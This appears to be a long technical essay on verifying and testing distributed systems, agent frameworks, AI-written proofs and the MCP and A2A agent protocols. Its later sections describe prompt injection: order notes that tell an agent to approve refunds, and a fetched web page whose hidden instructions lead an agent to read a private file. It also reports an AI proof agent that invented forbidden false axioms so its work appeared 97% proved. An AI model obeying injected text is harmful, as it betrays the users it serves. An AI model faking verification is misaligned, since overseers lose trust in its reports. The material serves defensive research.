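Two other bugs in HashiCorp Raft stop servers from making progress. One is in how followers handle snapshots. When a log grows too long, a server may replace its older entries with a snapshot of the resulting state. If a lagging follower needs entries that the leader no longer has, the leader sends the snapshot instead. In the Raft paper's design, a follower whose log conflicts with the snapshot discards the entire log, but in HashiCorp Raft the follower keeps it.

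The follower then has correct data but incorrect old log entries. When the leader sends the next entry, the follower compares the preceding one with its own log, finds a mismatch and rejects it. The leader responds with another snapshot, and the cycle repeats forever. In Antithesis's test, the follower was still stuck at entry 534 after the network recovered, while the other two servers had reached 569. The follower can also fill its disk with temporary snapshot files.

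The other bug affects planned changes of leader, for example before an upgrade. To hand over to B, leader A sets a flag that stops it from accepting new commands, then waits for B's log to catch up. If A loses the leadership to C during this wait, it stops sending entries to B, but nothing notifies the code waiting for B, so the flag stays set. Nothing seems wrong while C leads. But if A later wins an election, perhaps weeks later, it rejects every command until someone restarts it.

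Antithesis reported all three bugs to HashiCorp. Its article does not mention a reply or a fix, so anyone who uses the library should check the release notes for fixes.

### Broken rules, missing features and false assumptions

These bugs got past a proved design for different reasons:

| Bug | What the Raft paper has | What the TLA+ specification has | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower keeps its old log | A rule to discard it | No snapshots | The code breaks a written rule |
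| Flag blocks a re-elected leader | A core protocol that works without planned handovers | No planned handovers | The specification leaves out a feature |
| Heartbeat changes the term too early | An unstated assumption that each server does one thing at a time | Steps that cannot interrupt each other | The code does not honour an assumption |

The snapshot bug partly belongs in the second group too, since the formal specification leaves out snapshots. A programmer who implements the written rules literally may also create a similar endless loop, because a follower that has just discarded its log has no preceding entry to compare. HashiCorp avoided that loop by never discarding the log, which caused the loop it has now.

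Engineers can add a missing feature to the model. If the specification had included planned handovers and allowed the leader to lose its position during one, TLC could have found the stuck flag. Engineers have to repeat this work whenever the product gains a feature that affects the protocol.

False assumptions are harder to find, because both the proof and the code look right on their own. Adding a log entry is one step in the design, but HashiCorp's code has a gap in the middle:

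```
design:
  add_entry:    if role = leader then add (X, term) to the log

code:
  check_role:   if role = leader go to write_entry
  write_entry:  add (X, term) to the log
```

A checker that used the lower version and let a heartbeat arrive between the two lines would soon find the bug. But the engineer would have to suspect that the gap mattered before putting it in the model.

Lim and colleagues list other assumptions that implementers tend to miss. Raft assumes that a server can match every reply to the request that caused it, but plain network messages don't provide this matching automatically. Raft also assumes that a server saves its term and its vote together. HashiCorp Raft saves them as three separate values, so a crash between saves can leave the server with a record of a vote it never cast. According to Padhye, this may slow down an election but cannot break safety. An engineer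 who finds a departure from the design still has to work out whether it is harmful.

### Comparing the code with the specification

Conformance checking looks for places where the running code does not follow the specification, and there are two common approaches.

In trace checking, engineers record what the running system does, and a program tests whether the specification allows that sequence of steps. With the heartbeat race, the record would show A adding a client's command while it was a follower. Raft allows only a leader to do this, so the check would fail at step 7, even if later messages happened to arrive in an order that kept the copies the same. Chain of Blocks would miss that run because it checks only the final hashes. But trace checking covers only recorded runs, and the record has to be accurate. If A's two threads logged its term and role at slightly different moments, the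 checker could report a bug that isn't there or miss one that is.

The other approach is to generate tests from the specification. The model checker lists the possible sequences of steps, and a program turns each one into a test that runs the code through the same steps and compares the results with the specification's.

MongoDB, which makes a widely used database, tried both. Hirschhorn, Schvimer and a colleague describe the experiments in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (2020). For trace checking, the team recorded what MongoDB's servers did during tests with random inputs and compared the records with an existing specification of how the servers copy data. The specification was much more abstract than the code, and the server's state was spread over many threads. According to *Two attempts to compare a TLA+ spec with a C++ implementation*, the team cancelled the work when it grew to take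 more effort than it was worth.

Generating tests worked much better. The team tried it on the code in MongoDB's mobile software that merges changes made offline. They generated 4,913 tests from TLC's output, which together exercised every branch of the C++ code. The existing handwritten tests had covered 21% of the branches, and millions of runs with random inputs had covered 92%. This code was an easy target because it had only about a thousand lines, no interacting threads and a specification that the team wrote for the experiment. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, published by June 2025, describes both experiments.

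More recently, MongoDB has used generated tests for WiredTiger, its storage engine. The engineers specified the engine separately from the protocol that runs on top of it. Slides by Demirbas describe a tool that finds a set of paths covering all the states in the model and turns each path into a test. In one example from the slides, a transaction writes a value and prepares to commit. A second transaction starts, reading the database as it stands at time 3. The first then commits with time 2. The second must see the new value, and it has to wait if it tries to read before the commit. A programmer could easily overlook this order of events, but a tool that works through the whole model will include it.

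Generated tests would probably have caught HashiCorp's snapshot bug if the specification had included snapshots. One of the paths would have a follower with old entries receive a snapshot and then a new log entry, which the specification would require it to accept. The tests would not have caught the stuck flag, because tests generated from a specification cannot cover a feature it lacks. They would also have had trouble catching the heartbeat race, since an ordinary test cannot easily make two threads run with the timing that triggers it. Catching that bug requires fault injection like Antithesis's, either alone or combined with trace checking.

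### Specifications written by language models

Conformance checking needs a specification that matches the code's level of detail, and few teams have one. Language models could write it. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes attest, a tool in which a model writes a TLA+ specification from records of a program's behavior. In a test on etcd, the model's specification exposed a bug in how leases work. A lease is a claim that expires unless the client holding it renews it. After cancelling a lease, the client may still receive an old message that the renewal succeeded. The bug had been in etcd's public tracker since April 2026 and was still open when attest rediscovered it.

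A specification derived from a program's behaviour can also treat a bug as normal. If a model derived one from runs in which HashiCorp's follower rejected entries after a snapshot, the specification might require followers to keep their logs, and the code would conform to that wrong rule. Someone has to state independently what the program should do, for example, that a cancelled lease must never appear active.

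Models also make the opposite mistake and describe the textbook version of a system instead of its actual code. A model can use the Raft paper to write a specification that has valid syntax, runs in TLC and satisfies every invariant. The specification would still be wrong for HashiCorp's library, because its servers, unlike the library's, would handle each heartbeat in a single step. TLC would find no error, and the engineers might conclude that the library was safe. SysMoBench therefore scores conformance with the code separately from valid syntax when it tests models on writing TLA+ specifications of real systems, including the Raft code in etcd and Redis. The two can differ widely, as they did for GPT-4o's planning problems in the Planetarium benchmark.

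### Agent frameworks that repeat finished work

Agents depend on software meant to provide similar guarantees. An agent that handles refunds may have to wait a day for a manager's approval, or its server may crash halfway through. Frameworks for building agents therefore save checkpoints, records of progress from which a run can resume. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested whether five of these frameworks resume correctly. The tests used ordinary Python functions in place of language models and separately logged every external action, such as a payment.

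The frameworks' documentation differs on whether finished work may run again. CrewAI's documentation promises that it will not, and LangGraph's says that a resumed run does not repeat steps that succeeded. The documentation for LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that some finished work will run again and tells them to make it safe to repeat.

CrewAI broke its promise in a way that is hard to notice. Khan ran a workflow with two steps, let the first finish and made the second fail. When CrewAI restored the checkpoint, it ran the first step again. It had also reset the workflow's internal record to its starting values, so the final record looked as if the step had run once. Here is what that would mean for a refund:

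| Event | Refunds in the workflow's record | Refunds the customer has received |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays the refund | 1 | 1 |
| Server crashes before the agent writes to the customer | 1 | 1 |
| Framework restores the workflow from its starting values | 0 | 1 |
| Agent pays the refund again | 1 | 2 |
| Agent writes to the customer | 1 | 2 |

Anyone who looked only at the workflow's record would see nothing wrong. The error would appear in the bank statement.

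LangGraph's guarantee held when a run paused to wait for a person but failed when the process died. In a test with two tasks, LangGraph saved its progress five times, the last at the end of the run. Khan killed the process after each save, and the resumed run repeated finished work after each of the first four.

It also failed when several processes delivered the same approval at once, as might happen if a manager's browser resends a request that seems stuck. When Khan had 16 processes resume one waiting run at the same moment, the approved action ran 16 times, in all ten attempts with each of two databases. LangGraph ignored a second approval that arrived after the run had finished, so a developer who tested one delivery after the other would not find the fault. The risk lasts as long as the approved step. If that step waits several seconds for a language model before it makes a payment,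 another approval during the wait can trigger another payment.

LangGraph lets a developer go back to an earlier checkpoint and resume with a new answer, but it reused the first answer. Khan tested this 40 times with each of two Claude models, and every time the agent repeated the original action with the old value. A manager who tried to correct the amount of an approved refund could therefore cause a second payment of the original amount.

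Part of this problem comes from the interface. A second, identical approval may be an accidental repeat, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request to run the step again. Khan proves that no program can respond correctly to both if the messages contain nothing to tell them apart. A label on each request solves this, like the key on each payment.

The other two frameworks had different limits. After a crash in the middle of a step, pydantic-graph could not restore its own checkpoint. It avoided repeating a payment only because it never continued, and a liveness property rules out this kind of empty safety. AutoGen AgentChat passed the tests that applied to it, but it leaves developers to store the saved state themselves. Khan tested particular versions from July 2026 and did not measure how often these faults occur in real products.

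Khan also wrote a TLA+ model of how resuming should work. TLC searched up to 7.4 million states without finding a violation, and a separate machine-checked proof extended the result beyond the bounded search. But the model treated accepting an approval as a single step, so it could not represent two processes accepting the same approval. The same kind of false assumption caused the heartbeat race. Khan found the fault by testing LangGraph, then added a second model in which a process can read the "waiting for approval" flag before another has cleared it. In that model, TLC found the double acceptance within five steps.

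The repair, part of Khan's own package REMIT, depends on when the check happens. In the first version, a process had to claim the approval in the shared database when it saved the manager's answer. LangGraph saves that answer while the step is running, so the framework rejected the second process only after that process had carried out the action. Khan moved the claim to the moment when a process loads the checkpoint. In all ten attempts, one process then went ahead and the framework rejected the other before the step began. Developers have to switch this protection on, because LangGraph also loads checkpoints when someone only wants to look at a run, and if the protection were on by default, looking would use up the approval.

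A company can also replace the checkpoint system. DBOS, a durable-execution engine like Temporal, passed every test of this kind that Khan ran on it, but took about three to five times as long to respond to an approval. That delay would hardly matter for a refund that has waited a day for a manager.

Whichever framework the shop uses, the payment step should be safe to repeat. The shop can build the payment key from the order number and a number for the approved refund, and save it before the first attempt. A repeated step then sends the same key, and the provider ignores the duplicate request. If the step instead generates a random key each time it runs, the provider will treat the repeat as a new refund and pay twice.

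## Bugs in proved code: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar

HashiCorp's programmers wrote their own code from Raft's proved design, and the proof did not cover their mistakes. Some teams avoid this problem by proving the code as well. Their systems can still fail, because these proofs depend on a specification, tools and other software that nobody has proved.

### Proving that code follows a design

The usual method is a refinement proof, which shows that everything the code can do corresponds to something the design allows. Suppose the refund service keeps a table of payments and adds a row for each one. The design has only the number `paid`, so an engineer first defines how the two relate:

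```
paid = number of rows in the payments table for this order
```

The proof then has two parts. The first shows that the code starts in the same state as the design, because an empty table gives `paid = 0`. The second shows that each step of the code either leaves `paid` unchanged or changes it as `check_and_pay` would. Writing a line to a log leaves it unchanged. Adding the first row raises it from 0 to 1, which the design allows. If the code could add a second row, `paid` would go from 1 to 2. No step of the design does that, so the proof would fail and the engineer would find the bug.

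If both parts succeed, every run of the code matches a run of the design, and the code never pays twice. A refinement proof of HashiCorp's library would have failed at the heartbeat race, if the verifier accounted for both threads, because Raft has no step in which a follower adds a client's command to the log.

Everything that a proof assumes to be correct without proving it is called the trusted computing base. For a proved refund service, it would include the following:

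| Assumed to be correct | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| The specification | It limits the number of payments but not their amounts |
| The verifier | It accepts a false proof |
| The build tools that run the verifier | They report success after the verifier has crashed |
| The compiler | It turns correct source code into faulty machine code |
| Libraries and the language's runtime | A function reserves too little memory for a large file |
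| The code between the proved part and the network or disk | It treats half a message as a whole one |
| The operating system and hardware | A disk loses a write that it has confirmed |

### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for assumptions that fail in practice. They examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs of their code. They read the code and documentation, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others. They also ran the servers with a fuzzer, a program that exposes software to unusual inputs and conditions. It duplicated and reordered network packets, for example, and left disk writes incomplete.

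"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs across IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The last column of the table covers the shim layer, the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk.

| System | What the developers proved | Specification bugs | Verification tool bugs | Shim layer bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | A server library based on MultiPaxos, a protocol with the same purpose as Raft | 1 | 3 | 0 |
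| Verdi | A Raft server | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | A data store in which nobody sees an effect without its cause | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Nine of the eleven shim layer bugs could crash or hang a server. Others lost data. When Verdi saved a new snapshot, for example, it deleted the old one first, so a crash between the two steps left it with neither.

The tool bugs did no harm to a running server, but they could make a proof worthless. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's first message and ignored a second one reporting that the prover had crashed, so after a crash it accepted any program, even one with a false assertion. This was a realistic danger because the prover in IronFleet's own download package crashed on startup because of a mix of 32-bit and 64-bit files.

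The specification bug in IronFleet concerned repeated requests. Clients resend a request when they receive no reply, so the server has to recognize repeats and carry out each request only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A refund service built on the altered version could pay again each time a client resent a request. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug, saying that they already knew about the omission and that the application could filter out repeats. Both positions are reasonable, but someone who saw the word "verified" and did not read the specification could have assumed that the library's proof covered repeats.

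### Half a request and a repeated update

Verdi's servers receive client requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins. A program reading from the connection gets whatever has arrived so far, which Verdi's developers assumed would always be a complete request. If a client sent `refund order 1234` and only `refund ord` had arrived, the server would fail to parse the fragment and crash. The fix is to collect the pieces until the request is complete. The proof could not reveal the bug because the proved code took complete requests as its input.

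Chapar's bug produced wrong answers instead of a crash. Its servers sent updates to one another over UDP, which may lose packets, reorder them or deliver them twice. In the test that exposed the bug, client A writes two values in turn to an entry called `key`, client B reads the second and writes a reply, and client C reads from a different server:

| Step | Event | `key` on C's server |
|---|---|---|
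| 1 | A's first update arrives | NA |
| 2 | A's second update arrives | Request |
| 3 | B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" to another entry, and that update arrives | Request |
| 4 | A second copy of A's first update arrives | NA |
| 5 | C reads "Reply", then reads `key` | NA |

C sees a reply to a request that does not seem to exist, which Chapar's proof was supposed to rule out. Before applying an update, the server checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. An old update passes this check, so the server applies it again and overwrites the newer value.

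The protocol's proof is still valid because it assumes a network that delivers each update once. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* states that the proof assumed "no duplicates". Chapar's developers made the same point in their reply to the bug report and suggested replacing UDP or adding acknowledgments.

### Eight months without a protocol bug

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the three systems. They specifically looked for errors in how the systems implemented their protocols and found none. This is at least as important as the 16 bugs, since these protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

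For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unproved systems that companies use: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 confirmed bugs that affected correctness, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The comparison is rough because the unproved systems were mostly much larger, did far more and had many users to report problems, while the proved prototypes had almost no users. They warn against comparing the totals. Finding no bugs in a search also doesn't show that there are none.

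However, the result has a good explanation. A single programming mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, including the shim layer, but in proved code the specification or verifier must also contain a mistake that hides that particular error.

The 12 protocol bugs were also only about 2% of the total. Storage on individual servers accounted for 230 bugs and management tools for 160. Proving only the protocol would therefore have prevented some of the most difficult bugs but very few overall.

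### Testing only the boundary

Fonseca and colleagues concluded that developers should test what the proof assumes. The specification, shim layer and auxiliary tools usually come to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base, but all 16 bugs were there or close by. They built a test kit called PK that leaves the proved code alone and checks each of the three areas in a different way:

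- For the shim layer, small test programs take the place of Verdi's proved code. They check that messages arrive unaltered and that the log survives a crash, while the fuzzer disrupts the network and disk. A time limit catches servers that hang.
- For the verification tools, the kit submits programs that ought to fail. If one passes, the tools are broken.
- For the specification, the kit disables parts of the implementation and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may not require the missing behaviour.

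The kit detected 13 of the 16 bugs. It missed a Verdi crash caused by running out of memory, a verifier that reported success when a user interrupted it, and a Chapar test that checked the wrong variable. Because Fonseca and colleagues built the kit after finding the bugs, it would probably detect a smaller share of the bugs in a new system.

Testing specifications was also slow. The kit disabled code at random, and in one IronFleet function it needed 8,015 attempts on average to find a change that removed the protection against repeats and still passed verification. A developer who already suspects a gap can test for it directly. In the refund service, they would delete the check for an earlier payment and confirm that the proof then fails.

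### Proved compression and cryptography in 2026

In lean-zip, a similar recent case, ten AI agents wrote a data compression library in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so the theorem means little without lean-zip's further proofs about the compression format.

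kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in April 2026. A Claude agent, which had received the code without its theorems, ran more than 105 million fuzzing executions over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, a category of bug that has troubled compression software for decades. But it did find two bugs elsewhere.

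One bug was in the unverified code that reads archive files. The code didn't check the size stated in an archive, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of exabytes could crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory. When *n* was the largest value a 64-bit number can hold, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them. Any proof about a Lean program depends on the runtime handling memory correctly.

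Verifiers have had serious bugs too. Lean's kernel is a small program that checks every proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and both the kernel and a separate checker called nanoda accepted it. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two checkers. Lean fixed the kernel within days. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the kernel bug to prove that 0 = 1, and quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, as expecting more cases because AIs are very good at exploiting such bugs.

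An honest developer is unlikely to trigger this flaw, because doing so takes a deliberately malicious program. The risk is greater when a company accepts proofs from strangers, or from an AI agent that it rewards for passing the check. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends fuzzing verification tools like any other critical software. Fuzzing has already exposed errors in commercial tools that hardware companies rely on to approve chip designs.

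Two experts disagree about whether the proved parts of cryptographic code contain bugs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi places the other four inside the verified part, in specifications and proofs. They include a wrong constant and a missing step in the specification of an encryption scheme.

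Bhargavan (2026) wrote in February, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Bhargavan works at Cryspen, which maintains the library. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputed the claim the same day in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), where "CE Labs" is Kobeissi's name for Cryspen. Part of the disagreement may be about whether "verified code" includes the specification, though a user needs both the code and the specification to be right.

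The two agree on where most bugs occur. Bhargavan also helped build HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found errors in the unproved connecting code, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines of generated code.

### When AI writes the proofs

AI makes it practical for teams to prove more of their code, including parts of the verification tools, but it can't establish that a specification matches what people need.

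The developers of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses, needed three people and five months to verify it. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write a new proof in 11.4 hours for $467. The system had less to do than the people did, because it began with finished top-level specifications and a library of accepted facts.

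An earlier version of the system reported success on 97.1% of the proof, but an audit found 11 "proofs" that rested on axioms the agent had invented, although its prompt had forbidden new axioms. The verifier accepts axioms without proof, and ten of the 11 were false. Ordinary code enforced only one rule, a ban on changing the specification under proof, and that rule held in all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues then had code enforce the other rules as well. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it had been capable of doing the work properly.

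The agent may still write specifications for internal functions. This is safe as long as people set the top-level ones, because a weak internal specification makes the top-level proof fail. The danger is greater if the agent also writes the top-level specification.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, gives an example. AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software with 49,280 proof obligations, the individual claims that a verifier must settle. The verifier settled all of them. But in the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two inputs to the calculation of the encryption keys:

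```
standard:   key = hash(K, H, X, session_id)
agent:      key = hash(K, X, H, session_id)
```

No proof obligation covered the order of the inputs. For this module, the agents had proved only that the code was free of errors such as numeric overflow or reading outside an array. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed. Testing against independently written software was essential, because a test between two copies of the agents' own program would probably have passed, with both calculating the same wrong key.

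Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the hours of human work by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate is based on one comparison, in which a junior developer took about six weeks and supervising the agents on a similar task took about six hours. Some of the time saved would be well spent on reviewing specifications.

AI can also reduce how much people have to trust the verifier. Many verifiers rely on a solver to report that no counterexample exists. Nobody can inspect a bare "no", but the solver can supply a certificate, a list of small steps that a much simpler program can check. Take these four statements, which can't all be true:

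```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
```

The certificate needs two steps. If *x* is false, statement 1 requires *y* to be true, which violates statement 2, so *x* must be true. But then statement 3 requires *y* to be true, which violates statement 4. The checker only has to follow the listed steps, without searching for them.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build such checkers and prove them correct. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers that the verifier Verus had relied on to verify 20 programs, including the checkers themselves. The project also exposed errors in three older proof checkers and five solvers, including Z3, which both Verus and IronFleet's verifier use.

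Users no longer have to trust the solver for those answers, but the trusted computing base still includes compilers, the first stages of Verus's translation and the specifications. The agents' own tests did not reliably reveal mistakes in these parts. For one stage of the translation, the agents had to formally define what Verus's internal language means. Four of six independent reviews found errors in the definition, while the agents' tool reported full success every time. One reviewer got the system to certify a false result.

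Language models can also help review specifications. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct, uses a panel of models to do this. It treats the panel's verdicts as evidence, not proof, which is sensible because models may misread a requirement in the same way.

### Amazon's authorization engine

The strongest example of proof and testing together comes from AWS, which replaced the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services. The engine makes about a billion decisions per second for more than 200 services. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years building the new engine, which had to behave exactly like the old one (*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*).

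They wrote a simple specification and a fast implementation, both in Dafny, and proved that the two return the same result for every input. Wildcards are a good example. A customer's policy may allow access to files named `photo-*.jpg`, where the star stands for any characters. In simplified form, the specification is:

```
matches(pattern, text):
  if both are empty:          true
  if only pattern is empty:   false
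  if only text is empty:      pattern starts with * and
                              matches(rest of pattern, text)
  if pattern starts with *:   matches(rest of pattern, text) or
                              matches(pattern, rest of text)
  otherwise:                  the first characters agree and
                              matches(rest of pattern, rest of text)
```

A reader can check these lines by hand, but the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially when there are many stars. The real implementation avoids this growth and takes 220 lines, about half of them proof annotations. Engineers can keep making it faster, and customers will get the same decisions as long as the proof succeeds.

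The team also tested the specification itself. They proved 52 properties that it ought to have, for example that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule allowing it. They then compared an early version with the old engine on generated requests and found 13 differences. Finally, they used shadow testing, in which the new engine processed real requests alongside the old one but did not make the decisions. This revealed seven more differences, all due to errors or omissions in the specification.

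One arose because the team had left milliseconds out of the specification, thinking that nobody would need them. Suppose a policy allows access until half a second after noon, and a request arrives 0.7 seconds after noon. The old engine would refuse the request, but an engine that ignores milliseconds would treat both times as noon and allow it. The proof would have succeeded despite this mistake, because the code matched the specification.

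The final version matched the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> real decisions, and AWS put it into service in early 2024 without incident. AWS kept the old engine running in the background for another month, found no differences, and then switched it off. The new engine takes about 65% less time per decision on average. Amazon is reporting on its own product, but the scale of the comparison makes the result hard to dismiss.

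The team still has to trust the program that translates the engine from Dafny into Java, and about 1,500 lines describing how Java's libraries behave. The comparison with the old engine tested these too. Small, unrelated changes could also make Dafny's automatic prover fail on proofs that had worked before. These failures delayed releases by up to 14 days until the team rewrote the most fragile proofs.

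Most of the evidence for the specification came from a system that had been making these decisions for years. A shop building its first refund service has no such system, but it could compare the specification with refunds its staff handled by hand, and ask the staff about every case where the two differ.

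## Agent protocols in use: MCP and A2A, alone and combined

Unlike AWS, people verifying agent protocols have no older system to check a specification against. Most of the protocols' rules exist only as English text, which they first have to turn into a formal model. Several groups did this in 2026 and mostly found missing rules, especially about what happens when an agent uses several services at once.

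### One protocol for tools, another for agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema defining the inputs it accepts. The host, the application that runs the agent, shows this list to the language model. The model chooses a tool, and the server runs it and returns the result. Ten applications and twenty services could need 200 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but with MCP they need 30, one for each application and service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's software libraries a month.

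The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, address and login requirements. Another agent reads the card, logs in and hands over a task. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the remote agent's reasoning and tools stay hidden by design. Companies can therefore work together without revealing their software, but the agent that hands over a task can't see how the other agent carries it out. The Linux Foundation now hosts both A2A and MCP.

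The shop's support agent could use MCP to look up an order and call the payment tool, and A2A to ask the courier's agent whether the parcel was damaged on the way.

### Data that a model may obey

A customer can type anything into the notes field of an order form. A conventional program only stores the text, but an agent reads it alongside its own instructions and may approve a refund if the text tells it to. This attack is called prompt injection. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) treats this vulnerability as a basic difference from older web interfaces, where a schema fully determines the structure of each response.

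Agent protocols have schemas too, but these give little protection against injected instructions. Suppose the order-lookup tool returns three fields:

```
order_id:       a whole number
price:          a number
customer_note:  text
```

If a schema requires a price to be a number and a note to be text, a program can use it to reject a price that isn't a number. The program can't use it to reject an instruction in the note, because an instruction is also text. Encryption and login checks can establish who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether the agent should follow its instructions.

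### From specification text to a test on real software

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, present AgentThread, a system that looks for security gaps in agent protocols. They applied it to MCP, A2A and three others: the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which has strong identity checks, the Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. AgentThread works in five steps:

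1. Researchers collect each protocol's specification, schemas, examples and libraries. If these disagree, the specification's text takes precedence.
2. Partly automated software extracts the clauses that affect behaviour or security. It notes whom each clause applies to and whether it uses "must", "should" or "may". A validator rejects any clause whose source passage is not in the document. MCP yielded 37 clauses.
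3. The clauses become typed records with fixed fields, such as who acts, under what conditions, and what changes as a result.
4. A compiler turns the records into a TLA+ model. If a clause has two possible meanings, the model allows both as a nondeterministic choice. The model also labels each step as the protocol's, the environment's or an attacker's, so a counterexample shows whether the failure requires an attack.
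5. TLC checks each invariant in a separate run. Handwritten adapters then translate the steps of a counterexample into calls to the protocol's real library, to see whether the same failure occurs there. If there is nothing to call, the researchers check the source code to confirm that the protection is missing.

Each finding gets a label that depends on the wording of the specification:

| Label | Wording in the specification | Example | What a failure means |
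|---|---|---|---|
| Spec-mandated | "Must" | MCP servers must sanitize tool outputs | The software breaks the standard |
| Spec-recommended | "Should" | MCP clients should ask the user before sensitive operations | The software ignores advice |
| Framework hardening | Nothing | A2A agents should not pass on more authority than they have | The researchers think a rule is missing |

A fourth label, layer completeness, covers whole areas that a specification neglects, such as the life cycle of a session.

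The labels matter because a counterexample sounds like proof of a bug, and for framework hardening it isn't. In the A2A example, Zheng and Zhang's version of the invariant is:

```
for any two different agents A and B:
  permissions A gives to B  ⊆  permissions A originally had
```

If the support agent may refund up to 100 dollars, it must not be able to authorize the courier's agent to refund 500. A2A has no rule against this, and the model includes a step in which an attacker passes on too much authority. TLC was therefore almost certain to find a violation, and the counterexample shows little beyond the absence of the rule. In practice, the payment service might still refuse the 500-dollar refund under its own rules.

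### Thirty-five findings in five protocols

Zheng and colleagues applied 11 checks to each of five protocols. Across the 55 combinations, they report 35 findings, 10 passes, and 10 cases where the check did not apply. MCP failed all ten checks that applied to it, while A2A passed four of its ten.

The Agent Client Protocol does not limit where a coding agent can write files, which they consider the most severe problem in any single protocol. Text hidden in a code repository could therefore lead the agent to change sensitive files outside the project.

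Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the 35 findings, and the other 23 concern only the specification. The count of 12 may be too low, because the paper's summary of its tests also lists confirmed findings for ANP and the Agent Client Protocol that its main table counts as unconfirmed. TLC found only 24 violated invariants in the five single-protocol models, so some of the 35 findings probably come from reading the specification and not from a counterexample.

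The paper also reports 80 implementation tests, but this is not the number of faults found. Of these tests, 64 concern the five protocols' libraries, nine concern combinations of protocols, and seven use example servers from the MCP project. Some tests run the software, while others only confirm that the code lacks a certain function. In one case, MCP's session handling failed a check in TLC, but the real software was safer than the model because the web layer beneath it made up for the gap.

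The models are small. TLC explored runs of at most about 12 operations, and the MCP model had three sessions, three tools and eight messages. Models this small can show that an attack is possible, since a host with thirty tools can usually do whatever a host with three can. But the properties that passed were shown to hold only within these bounds.

### A duty to sanitize that nobody has defined

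According to Zheng and colleagues, the clearest breach of a standard is in how MCP handles tool results. The specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs", but when Zheng and colleagues sent five texts containing instructions through MCP's reference library, all five came out unchanged. They also tested three official example servers, which fetch web pages, query a database and work with code repositories. All 11 of their injected texts got through.

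These results seem reliable, but whether they show a breach is debatable. The rule applies to servers, and a general-purpose library can't determine which text a particular server should remove. The example servers are therefore better evidence of a breach than the library.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, keeps the requirement but doesn't define "sanitize", so nobody can write a test that settles whether a server complies. For a web page, sanitizing means marking special characters so that a browser displays them as text instead of running them as code. English has no special characters that separate instructions from information. A server that removed every command from the pages it fetched would also remove most of the text of a recipe.

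The specification's requirements are weaker for the client, the part of the host that communicates with the server. A client "should" validate results before passing them to the model, show the user what it is about to send, and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. These measures are more practical than removing every instruction, but a client can omit them without violating a "must" requirement.

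The tests show only that the injected text can reach the language model. Neither the protocol nor TLC can determine whether the model follows it, because that depends on the model and the text.

### Two servers that both work correctly

Zheng and colleagues' main example comes from the security company Snyk. An agent has access to two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to a simple text format. The user asks for a summary of a web page.

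| Step | Event | Why neither server objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The web server fetches the page, which contains hidden instructions | Fetching pages is its job |
| 2 | The agent follows the instructions and asks the file server for a private file | The file server has permission to read it |
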